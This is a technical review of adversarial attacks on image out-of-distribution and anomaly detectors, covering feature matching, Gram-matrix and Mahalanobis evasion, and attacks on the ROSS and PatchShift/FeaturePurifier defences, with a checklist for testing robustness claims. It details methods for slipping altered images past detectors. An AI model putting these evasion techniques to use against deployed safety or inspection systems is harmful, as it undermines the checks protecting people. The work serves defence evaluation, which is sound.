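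The L2 budget of 10 was also as large as in their attack on the Mahalanobis detector. The greatest possible L2 distance between two 32-by-32 colour images is √3072, or about 55, so this budget is 18% of the maximum and allows a change that would be obvious in a photograph.

Matching scores doesn't show how low an attacker could push them. An attack that minimised Δ might give OOD images lower scores than normal images and bring the AUROC well below 50. But the attack that matched scores controlled only each image's total over layers, so a noise image could have a large deviation at one layer and unusually small ones elsewhere. A defender who set a separate threshold for each layer might still catch such an image, though the attacker could add those thresholds to the objective.

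### Small changes to photographs

It is unclear whether an attacker could disguise a real OOD photograph within a budget of 8/255. Large changes can control Gram matrices. Neural style transfer, for example, alters an image by gradient descent until its first-order Gram matrices resemble those of a painting. But the Gram detector works best with early layers, where features reflect edges and textures, and a small change may not alter these features enough to bring an OOD photograph into the normal range.

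Later studies don't settle whether Gram-matrix detectors withstand detector-aware attacks. Borji, and separately Stoica and colleagues, ran such attacks on other scores. Lorenz and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.07 for "Gram", but that figure comes from PGD on the classifier alone and may be for a different detector.

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on small changes. Its attack altered CIFAR-10 photographs by at most 0.03 per colour value, or about 8/255, so that a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. The attack also reduced the difference between the features of the altered images and those of normal images. It altered 250 images at once and compared them as a group with the normal images.

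When Kaya and colleagues targeted only the fifth layer, a test on 100 images detected the attack 3% of the time at that layer but 100% of the time at the 14th. When they targeted every layer, the detection rate was at most 3% at each layer, and the network still mislabelled 97% of the images. A small perturbation budget can therefore be enough to control many layers at once, at least for photographs that start out in-distribution. They also used the attack to disguise OOD images from a detector published in 2021, but that detector doesn't use Gram matrices.

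Their layer tests averaged features over neighbouring positions, which can hide differences that a Gram matrix measures. Suppose channel 2 in the earlier example changes from (0, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 0). Its average stays the same, but its correlation with channel 1 rises from 2 to 7. The attack also makes images look normal as a group, while the Gram detector scores each image separately.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes an attack that does target Gram matrices, but the paper's detector is for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a network during training. The adaptive attacker trains the network so that images with the trigger have nearly the same Gram matrices, at orders 1 to 4, as clean images of the target class. This training significantly reduced both the network's accuracy on clean images and the trigger's success rate.

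An attacker can't retrain a finished classifier, so the result is little evidence of how well the OOD detector would withstand an attack. The objective could still be useful, because the squared difference between two Gram matrices has a gradient even when both lie inside the normal range, and it doesn't jump when the predicted class changes.

A direct test would start from unaltered OOD photographs, such as SVHN images, and minimise Δ, computed with all ten orders and a numerically stable root. Running several hundred steps at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 would show how much protection the correlations give. Reporting the deviation at each layer would also show whether the early layers are harder to bring into range.

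## Can an attacker ignore the score and copy the features of a normal image?

The attacks on Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and Gram-matrix detectors mostly followed the gradient of a particular score or of a stand-in for it. In feature matching, the attacker ignores the score. The attacker picks a real in-distribution image x′ and changes an OOD image x until the network computes nearly the same features for both, by minimising

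‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

A detector that uses only these features computes some function d(f(x)). If f(x) equals f(x′), the two scores are equal, whatever d is. Making d non-differentiable, for example by counting neighbours' labels or rounding the result, gives no protection because the attacker never differentiates d. The attacker needs only the network's gradient, and a network trained by backpropagation has one.

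In practice the attacker never matches the normal image's features exactly, so the score d must change little over the remaining difference. A Mahalanobis score can still change noticeably, so it helps to copy an image whose score is well below the threshold.

Some detectors shift the image before scoring it, so the attacker has to match the features of the shifted image. Liang and colleagues attacked ODIN this way, starting from noise and matching the logits that the network computes after the shift. The AUROC was 50.0 for all 16 combinations of temperature and shift size they tried.

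### Matching an X-ray to a thousand photographs

Liang and colleagues add a little random noise to an OOD image and then use a form of PGD to lower the squared feature difference. On ImageNet, they run the attack for 10,000 steps.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three starting images: a chest X-ray, a CT image of a lung and random noise. The attack altered each starting image to match the features of each photograph in turn, at the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 (512 features) and of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network (1,024 features). The average error was mostly below 0.1% of the photograph's largest feature. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability on the altered images.

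| Starting image | L2 budget | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 5 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| Lung CT | 5 | 63.3 | 65.1 |
| Random noise | 20 (ResNet), 30 (DenseNet) | 50.0 | 50.0 |

An L2 budget of 5 is small for images with 150,528 values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it corresponds to changing every value by about 3 steps out of 255. The budgets for noise correspond to about 13 and 20 steps.

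Liang and colleagues describe all these AUROCs as close to guessing, but 63 to 65 is higher than a near-perfect match should give. If some altered images matched perfectly and the rest failed completely, the failures would have to make up about 27% to 30% of the total. Small errors that lowered the confidence of many images could also produce these AUROCs. The error is also measured against the largest feature, which makes it look smaller than it is for typical features. If the largest feature is 5 and a typical one is 0.5, an error of 0.1% of the largest is 1% of the typical one.

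However, the AUROC understates the danger because it averages over all 1,000 photographs. An attacker who wants to get one X-ray accepted needs to match only one photograph well, and can choose the easiest.

In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) tested the same altered images on two scores. They attacked a 1.8-billion-parameter version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. They altered each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to copy the features of a random CIFAR-100 image. The AUROC fell from 87.6 to 50.3 for a nearest-neighbour score and from 94.2 to 49.5 for a softmax score computed from the class names. They removed the copied image from the stored training images before scoring, so the altered image had to resemble other normal images too.

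They describe the changes as invisible to people, but they limited only the number of steps. With their step size, 250 steps could move a pixel value by about a quarter of its range, so the result doesn't show what the attack could do within a budget of 8/255.

With CLIP, the attacker doesn't need a normal image to copy. The network places captions and images in the same feature space, so the features of a caption such as "this is a photo of a beagle" can serve as the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) altered noise images to move their features towards those of such captions. A detector that compares images with the class names then had an AUROC of 0.2% on a pet-breed task and 0% on a 20-class ImageNet task. Both values are far below the 50% expected from random guessing because the noise images ended up closer to the captions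 than real photographs are.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the same noise images on a CLIP model they had not used in the attack. The AUROC was 79.6 and 71.6, and at the usual threshold the model still accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of the images.

### What counting images and features proves

Liang and colleagues attribute their success to dimensionality reduction. Each of the 150,528 values in an image has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is 2 to the power of 1,204,224. A vector of 512 features, stored as 32-bit numbers, has at most 2 to the power of 16,384 possible values, so many images must share a feature vector.

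The count doesn't show which images share a feature vector. A network could give each normal image its own vector and map all other images to one further vector. Images would then share a vector, as the count requires, but no OOD image would have the same features as a normal one.

To rule out such cases, Liang and colleagues assume that the network maps each OOD image to a random feature vector, with all vectors equally likely. Every vector would then almost certainly have some OOD image that maps to it. But trained networks give similar images similar features, and ResNet-18's penultimate features can't be negative, so many vectors never occur.

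We also can't infer from the count what an attacker can do with a small budget, because the count is the same however strongly a network's features react to small changes. About 2 to the power of 615,000 images lie within 8/255 of a given one, still far more than there are feature vectors. If features were assigned to images at random, one of these images would almost certainly match any chosen photograph. But if a network's features hardly react to small changes, all these images have nearly the same features, and none of them matches a photograph whose features are very different.

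### A null space with three pixels

Liang and colleagues' other argument concerns a single linear layer, z = Wx. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the input can change in some directions without changing the output. These directions form the null space of W, which has at least 150,016 dimensions for a layer with 150,528 inputs and 512 outputs.

Take three pixels and two features:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

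z₂ = x₂ + x₃

A normal image (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) has the features (0.8, 1.0). Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) leaves both features unchanged, so the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) has the same features.

Suppose the attacker starts from the OOD image (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), whose features are (1.0, 0.2). To copy the normal image's features, the pixel changes must satisfy δ₁ + δ₂ = −0.2 and δ₂ + δ₃ = 0.8. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives δ₃ − δ₁ = 1, so the first or third pixel must change by at least 0.5. The changes (−0.5, 0.3, 0.5) work and give the image (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, therefore cannot match the features, even though infinitely many images have them.

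More pixels help the attacker. Suppose a feature adds up 150,528 pixel values, each with a random plus or minus sign. Two noise images typically differ by about 160 in this feature, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 in the right direction changes the feature by about 4,700. Matching 512 features at once is harder than matching one, but this effect may help explain Fort's results on enlarged images.

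Many deep networks are piecewise linear because their units set negative values to zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, a pixel change δ changes the features by exactly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels. The null-space argument then applies to J. When a unit switches, J changes and the attack has to recompute the gradient. Finding out whether the attack can match the features within its pixel budget therefore takes experiments on the particular network and images.

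Liang and colleagues attacked JEM, a classifier that also learns how likely an image is under the training data. They started from noise and matched only the logits, but many of the resulting images looked like CIFAR-10 pictures, so they were no longer clearly OOD. The attack worked better when it started from a coloured spiral. The resulting images belonged to no CIFAR-10 class, and the AUROC was 55.9 for JEM's likelihood and 51.3 for its softmax score.

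### Matching every layer

Suppose a detector uses a total of 1,024 channel averages from five layers of a CIFAR network. An image has 3,072 values, so to a linear approximation the attacker can change it in at least 2,048 independent directions without changing those averages. Without averaging, one early layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 values, and matching them all exactly would usually mean copying the image. Averaging over positions reduces the detector's computation, but it also gives the attacker this freedom.

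Copying a normal image's features is difficult because an image that matches well at one layer may match poorly at another. Kaya and colleagues measured how far ship images were from horse images at different layers of a ResNet-50. The rank correlation between these distances was 0.77 for layers 2 and 5, but only 0.16 for layers 2 and 14. When they copied the features of a single guide image at all layers, the attack changed 99% of the labels. But statistical tests on groups of 100 altered images detected the attack 78% of the time on average across layers, and every time at the layer where they worked best.

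Their statistical indistinguishability attack, which passed such tests at every layer, instead copies a whole group of normal images. It minimises

γ · Σₗ MMDₗ(G, X) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ, tⱼ)

where X is the set of altered images, G is a set of normal guide images, and L is the classifier's error on the target label tⱼ. MMDₗ, the maximum mean discrepancy at layer l, compares the average similarity of features within each group with the similarity between the groups. It is close to zero when the two groups have the same distribution.

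This objective lets an altered image resemble different normal images at different layers. For instance, Kaya and colleagues made a picture of a candle pass as a bow tie. At layer 7, its closest normal images were ones that the network classified as an orange. At layer 12 they were ones it classified as a lampshade, and at layer 17 as a bow tie.

The weight γ controls a trade-off. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 images changed by at most 0.03 per value. The detector here compares the penultimate features of 300 altered images with those of normal ones.

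| γ | Label changed | Tests that detected the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

Kaya and colleagues then tried the attack, without adapting it, on four detectors that judge one image at a time. The figures below are the percentage of normal images that each detector wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the altered ones, and random guessing would wrongly flag 95%.

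| Detector | What it measures | PGD | Indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Density of the penultimate features | 40 | 95 |
| I-Defender | Fit to a mixture of Gaussians for each class | 34 | 92 |
| Odds | How the logits react to noise | 56 | 88 |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours at every layer | 83 | 90 |

I-Defender is the detector in this group most similar to the Mahalanobis detector, and it lost almost all its ability to detect the attack. JTLA is the most similar to deep k-nearest neighbours, but it was already weak against PGD, so its result is less informative.

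In the one test with OOD images, Kaya and colleagues changed each pixel value in SVHN house-number images by at most 0.01. The detector was ReAct, which caps the penultimate features before computing the energy score. Its FPR95, the share of house numbers it accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, rose from 19% to 95%.

The copies aren't perfect, and the group detector found the attack 78% of the time when it had 1,000 altered images to learn from and another 1,000 to test. The attack also depends on knowing the network. On a second ResNet-50 that the attacker had not used, it changed only 46% of the labels, and tests on 100 images detected it up to 84% of the time.

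### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

Matching the features of a normal image does not defeat a detector that also uses the pixels. Liang and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of features and then rebuilds the image from them. The detector measures the difference between the image and its reconstruction, which should be small for images like those the autoencoder was trained on.

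Suppose the autoencoder compresses images with the three-pixel layer above and reconstructs the normal image (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) perfectly. The altered image (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) has the same features, so it gets the same reconstruction. Copying the features makes the OOD image easier to catch, because it now differs from its reconstruction by 0.2 in every pixel and the detector can flag that difference.

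Liang and colleagues didn't test this, and they name two weaknesses. First, an autoencoder may also reconstruct OOD images well, unless its designers limit its capacity. Second, pixel differences are a poor measure of similarity, especially in medicine. If the reconstruction shows the same heart in a slightly different shape, the error can be large enough to cause a false alarm.

Instead of copying features, an attacker can also lower the reconstruction error directly by following its gradient. Sehwag and colleagues report that altered OOD images evaded MagNet, an autoencoder-based defence, at a high rate except on handwritten digits. A detector that checked both the features and the reconstruction would be harder to fool, because an image that exactly copies a normal image's features can have a low error only if it also looks like that normal image. The attacker could still search for an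 image that passes both checks without copying the features of any particular image.

### A density model over pixels

Liang and colleagues failed to break one method, which Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built from two density models over the pixels. Each is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, one fitted to normal images and the other to a large collection of other images. If a(x) and b(x) are the two densities, sⱼ(x) is the network's softmax probability for class j, and K is the number of classes, the final probability is

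pⱼ(x) = ( sⱼ(x) · a(x) + b(x) / K ) / ( a(x) + b(x) )

With ten classes and a softmax probability of 0.99, the result is 0.98 if the density a is 100 times the density b, but only 0.11 if b is 100 times a. An attacker who copies a normal image's features also copies the 0.99, but not the densities, because those depend on the pixels.

Meinke and Hein can also bound the confidence for every image within a distance R of a starting point. They assume that an attacker moves R closer to the centre of every Gaussian that models normal images and R farther from the centre of every other Gaussian. No image within distance R can do better, and the bound holds whatever the network computes.

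The test used noise images, within regions where the method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1 times the uniform value. PGD with 500 steps and 50 restarts left the method's AUROC at 100 on all five datasets, while a Mahalanobis detector at the penultimate layer had an AUROC of 0.0 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Meinke and Hein chose densities that provably favour the OOD mixture far from the normal images. This explains the method's resistance better than the lack of dimensionality reduction in the mixtures, which Liang and colleagues credit. They also attacked Glow, a generative model whose internal representation has as many dimensions as the image. They altered a coloured spiral to match the likelihoods of 160 face photographs, and the two sets of likelihoods were almost identical. Keeping all the dimensions therefore doesn't help if the final score is a single number that an attacker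 can change freely.

That protection doesn't extend to images near the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* reports the following AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with OOD images altered by at most 0.01 per value:

| OOD data | Mixture model, no attack | Mixture model, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
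| CIFAR-100 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 13.0 |
| SVHN | 97.1 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| LSUN classrooms | 99.3 | 38.2 | 13.6 |

Liang and colleagues started most of their CIFAR attacks from noise. If they also started the attacks here from noise, those attacks failed in the case that the mixture model handles best.

The method also trains the network and the densities together, so it isn't post-hoc, and it needs a large set of OOD images. Test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. Liang and colleagues add that Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit to high-dimensional data such as medical images.

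Guarantees for images closer to the training data need a different kind of training. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* computes how far each layer's values can move within the budget and trains the network to keep the resulting confidence low. For a house-number classifier, this training guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3 on three sets of photographs at a budget of 0.03. For CIFAR-10, the network with the best trade-off guaranteed AUROCs of only 38.0 to 55.2 on three natural OOD datasets at a budget of 0.01.

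## Do smoothing, random shifts and feature purification repair these detectors?

A defender can change how the detector scores an image without retraining the classifier. ROSS, a defence by Stoica and colleagues, scores many noisy copies of the image. Khan and Krawczyk's defence scores shifted views of the image and corrects those views' features. Both defences raise the AUROC under attack, but most of the attacks in their tests were not designed to get around the defence.

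### A median over noisy copies

ROSS works with any base score, such as energy or fDBD. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and computes the base score of every copy. It then takes the median m of these scores and their median absolute deviation d, the median distance of the scores from m. If five copies score 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 20, then m is 8.0 and d is 0.1. The outlier of 20 has almost no effect on either number.

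Stoica and colleagues expect normal images to have stable scores and OOD images to have unstable ones. But some OOD images have scores that are stable and clearly abnormal, so ROSS rewards stability only in images that already look normal. It uses a threshold t, set so that 95% of held-out normal images have a median below it. The final score is

S(x) = m, if m ≥ t

S(x) = m − λ (t − m) / d, if m < t

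where λ is 0.05. With t = 10, the image in the example gets 8 − 0.05 · 2 / 0.1 = 7. A less stable image with the same median and d = 1 gets 7.9.

The reward never moves an image across t, because it only lowers scores that are already below t. With t as the cut-off, ROSS therefore accepts exactly the same images as the median alone. On CIFAR-10, with generalised entropy as the base score, Stoica and colleagues report an FPR95 of 53.79 for the median and 45.77 for ROSS, a difference that is only possible at a cut-off other than t. On CIFAR-100 the two figures are 69.45 and 69.48.

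The assumption about stability also fails on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Detecting OOD images by their instability alone gave an AUROC of 70.45 on CIFAR-10, but 34.35 on CIFAR-100 and 38.44 on ImageNet. Values below 50 mean that the normal images were usually less stable than the OOD images.

### What the noise buys and what it costs

When the attacker disguises OOD images at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS raises the AUROC of fDBD from 17.86 to 58.81. The AUROC is similar, at 59.10, when the attacker alters normal images instead. But FPR95 against disguised OOD images is still 82%, so the detector accepts most of them. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rises from 11.02 to 44.72, which is still worse than guessing. ROSS helps more at 4/255, where it raises the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 43.52 to 74.58 and lowers FPR95 from 96% to 61%.

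The amount of noise controls the trade-off between detection performance on clean and attacked images. The table gives AUROCs for ROSS with generalised entropy on CIFAR-10, where the attack alters OOD images to look normal.

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 77.65 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 79.34 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.78 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
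| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.71 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss on clean images as minimal. Compared with the lowest noise level, AUROC falls by 6.4 points and FPR95 rises from 32% to 46%. With fDBD, ROSS reaches 86.64 on clean images, but the paper gives no clean figure for fDBD without ROSS, so the exact loss is unknown. Computing time rises only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because a graphics processor can score all the copies at once.

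Noise can help because PGD tunes its changes to one exact image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR image by an L2 distance of about 5.5, roughly three times as far as changing every value by 8/255. Changes that work only in a small region around the attacked image may therefore fail on most noisy copies. But if the score were a linear function of the pixels, noise would raise it as often as it lowered it. The median over many noisy copies would then equal the attacked image's score without noise, so the defence would have no effect.

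Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that when a classifier randomly transforms images before labelling them, its apparent robustness comes from errors the randomness introduces, which also lower accuracy on clean images. When they trained classifiers to cope with the transformations, clean accuracy recovered but attacks became much more successful. ROSS uses classifiers without such training, so its protection may also come from these errors, though no one has tested this for OOD scores.

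### The attack aimed at the wrong score

In the main tests of ROSS, the attacker follows the gradient of the base score on the image without noise, and ROSS then scores the resulting image. The 58.81 therefore measures how well images made to fool fDBD also fool ROSS, which is weaker evidence of robustness than a test that attacks ROSS itself.

Stoica and colleagues argue that the median and the deviation are "inherently resistant" to gradient-based attacks because computing them takes no gradients. This doesn't follow, because how a detector computes its score doesn't restrict how an attacker searches, and computing Mahalanobis distance takes no gradients either. Once the noise is fixed, the median is the score of the middle copy, so it has a gradient whenever the base score does, except at ties.

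The only new obstacle is that the noise changes from one evaluation to the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences. The attacker optimises the average score over the noise ε, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ s(x + ε) ] = E[ ∇s(x + ε) ]

At each step the attacker draws several noisy copies and averages their gradients.

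An appendix to the ROSS paper reports one such attack, aimed directly at ROSS on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It did less damage than the attack on the base score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can reuse the images made for the base score, so the best attack on ROSS must be at least as strong as that earlier attack. Stoica and colleagues take the result as support for their main tests, but it shows that this particular attack was far from the best.

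They cite two papers to explain why averaging should not help, and neither supports leaving the noise out of the attack:

- Gao and colleagues found that averaging brings little benefit when a defence has little randomness. But their ordinary PGD still included the defence, with one fresh random draw at every step. With enough steps, it broke five earlier defences with success rates of 96.1% to 100%. The corresponding attack on ROSS would add new noise at each step, which the main tests never do.
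- Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacked classifiers that combine predictions over noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues cite them for the claim that averaged gradients vary too much to be useful. Salman and colleagues suspected high variance only in a different method, which estimates the gradient from scores alone. Averaging true gradients gave their strongest attacks.

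Salman and colleagues found that their attack with one copy was weaker than attacking the classifier without noise. The attack grew stronger as they added copies and stopped improving noticeably at 128, so a weak result with five copies is not surprising. They reused the same noise at every step to keep the attack stable.

The attacker's choice of objective also matters. In the example with scores of 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 20, the average is 10.4 and the median is 8.0. The image already passes a threshold of 10 because its median is below the threshold, but an attacker who lowers the average would spend most of the effort on the outlier. An image passes ROSS if at least 13 of its 25 copies score below t, so an attacker could use a sigmoid to approximate the number of copies below t, as in the attack on deep k-nearest neighbours, and increase that number.

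Stoica and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, which use no gradients. They report that these could not reliably fool ROSS within 8/255 and needed much larger changes, but they don't name the attacks or give figures. Salman and colleagues found their own gradient-free attack "quite weak" even where averaged gradients worked well, so the failure of a gradient-free attack is, by itself, only weak evidence of robustness.

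An earlier detector also relied on how scores react to noise. It flagged images whose outputs were unusually stable, because PGD often produces such images. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, an attack defeated this detector on every image by matching both the logits of a normal image and its stability under noise, using 40 noisy copies per step. ROSS instead treats stability as a sign that an image is normal, so if PGD makes a disguised OOD image unusually stable, ROSS will rate it as even more normal.

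Randomness has a further drawback if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, because an image with a 10% chance of passing each time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly for this reason, and finds that defences often don't need it to stay robust. Taking the median of 25 copies limits the problem. Using the same noise for every image would remove it and make ROSS easier to test.

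### Shifted views and corrected features

Khan and Krawczyk protect a nearest-neighbour detector, the one for product inspection that their DistanceProbe attack had defeated. Their defence has two parts.

DINOv2 divides a picture into a fixed grid of 14-by-14-pixel patches, and an attacker tunes the pixel changes to fit this grid. PatchShift removes up to seven rows of pixels from the top and up to seven columns from the left, so the changes no longer line up with the patches. It scores the original view and seven randomly shifted ones, then takes the median distance at each position.

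FeaturePurifier is a small network that corrects each patch's features p before the search for neighbours:

h(p) = p + V₂ · max(0, V₁p + c₁) + c₂

V₂ and c₂ start at zero, so the network initially changes nothing. Training then adjusts it to map the features of altered pictures back to those of the originals, and to leave the originals' features unchanged. The training pictures are the one to eight flawless reference pictures, each in four noisy versions and one version altered by PGD.

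The attack on these training pictures can only make flawless products look defective. The network is never trained on defective patches altered to look flawless, which is what an attacker would need to get a bad product accepted. The published tests alter both kinds of picture at once, so they don't show how well the defence handles each.

With four reference pictures and a budget of 8/255, the AUROCs for whole pictures were:

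| Data | Attack, no defence | Same attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence | Change without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 25.8 | 76.2 | 67.1 | +0.2 |
| VisA | 24.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 | −1.7 |
| MPDD | 32.1 | 59.4 | 55.4 | −2.4 |

The gain of about 27 points in the paper's abstract matches the gain on MPDD, which was the smallest of the three. The gains on the other two datasets were about 50 and 37 points. The loss on unaltered pictures was at most 3.5 points for any dataset and number of reference pictures. The loss in locating defects was larger on MPDD, where the overlap between marked and true defects fell from 90.5% to 84.4%.

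The averages hide large differences between products. On MVTec-AD under the ordinary attack, the defended detector scored 99.9 on leather but 24.1 on screws, so it still usually rated flawless screws as more suspicious than defective ones.

FeaturePurifier provides almost all of the benefit when deciding whether to accept or reject a product. On MVTec-AD, it scored 78.4 alone, while PatchShift scored 53.7 alone and the two together scored 76.2. PatchShift mainly helps to locate defects.

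### How strong was the adaptive attack?

The adaptive attack averaged gradients over ten random shifts at each step, using the exact gradient of FeaturePurifier and an approximate gradient for the shift itself. It lowered the AUROC by a further 9 points on MVTec-AD and 4 on MPDD, but on VisA it was slightly weaker than the attack that ignored the defence. As with ROSS, the VisA result means the search fell short of what an informed attacker can achieve.

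Two changes would probably make it stronger. The first is to use the exact gradient of the shift instead of an approximation, which is possible because a shift by a known amount only removes some pixels and copies the rest. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* similarly argues that, against a defence that randomly drops pixels and then reconstructs the image, an attacker should approximate only the reconstruction, because dropping pixels already has a gradient. The second is to average over all 64 possible shifts, eight in each direction, instead of sampling ten.

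Small random crops have failed as a defence before. One defence classified 30 random crops of an image and took a majority vote, but Gao and colleagues fooled it on 99% of images by attacking a single random crop at each step.

Khan and Krawczyk present two further results as signs of real robustness. A single-step attack was less effective than PGD, so one common sign of gradient masking was absent. The AUROC also fell smoothly as the budget grew, reaching 67.0 on MVTec-AD and 54.3 on VisA at 16/255. But the attack in that test was not designed to account for the defence, so the smooth decline doesn't show how the AUROC would change under a stronger attack.

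They also report AUROCs of 93.6, 84.3 and 73.3 under an L2 budget of 64/255, or about 0.25. These high scores mostly reflect how small the budget is. In an image with about 600,000 values, changing every value by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 24, nearly a hundred times the budget.

### A checklist for robustness claims

These tests, and the failures of earlier detectors, suggest six checks:

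1. Attack the score that the defender actually uses, including any noise, shifts and corrections.
2. Average the gradients over the randomness, and add samples and steps until the attack stops improving.
3. Increase the budget until the AUROC is close to zero. If it stays high, the attack is failing.
4. Try to copy the features of a normal image.
5. Run a gradient-free search on the detector's final score, and report its size and results.
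6. Set the threshold on normal images that the defender has not used to fit the detector, and report how many others it rejects.

| Check | ROSS | PatchShift and FeaturePurifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed score | One test at 4/255, weaker than the attack on the base score | One test at 8/255, weaker than the ordinary attack on VisA |
| Averaged gradients | Five noisy copies | Ten shifts |
| Larger budgets | Up to 8/255; AUROC still above 50 on CIFAR-10 | Up to 16/255; AUROC still above 50 |
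| Feature matching | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient-free search | Reported without figures | Not reported |
| Held-out threshold | Yes, for t | No threshold, only AUROC |

Feature matching would be a particularly useful test, because neither defence removes the weakness it exploits. Against ROSS with a score computed from the features, the attacker could minimise

E[ ‖f(x + ε) − f(x′ + ε)‖² ]

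where x′ is a normal image and both images receive the same noise. If the features match closely for most noise draws, the two images have nearly the same median and deviation, and therefore nearly the same ROSS score. Against FeaturePurifier, an attacker could match the patch features of a flawless picture in all the shifted views. The purifier sees only those features, so it would correct both pictures in the same way. It is an open question whether a budget of 8/255 is enough for either attack.

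The AUROCs for both defences are therefore upper limits on their robustness. ROSS also has no published results with Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or Gram-matrix scores, so its benefit for those detectors is unknown.

Defenders who can train a new network can also use adversarial training. In Khan and Krawczyk's comparison, PatchGuard, a detector trained on adversarial images, scored higher under attack than their defence on VisA (75.8 against 61.8) and MPDD (70.6 against 59.4), but lower on MVTec-AD (68.3 against 76.2). For OOD detection, Mirzaei and Mathis (2025) present AROS in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. AROS combines adversarial training with a layer designed to pull disturbed features back to a stable point. They report that it raised detection performance under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and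 CIFAR-100 as OOD data.
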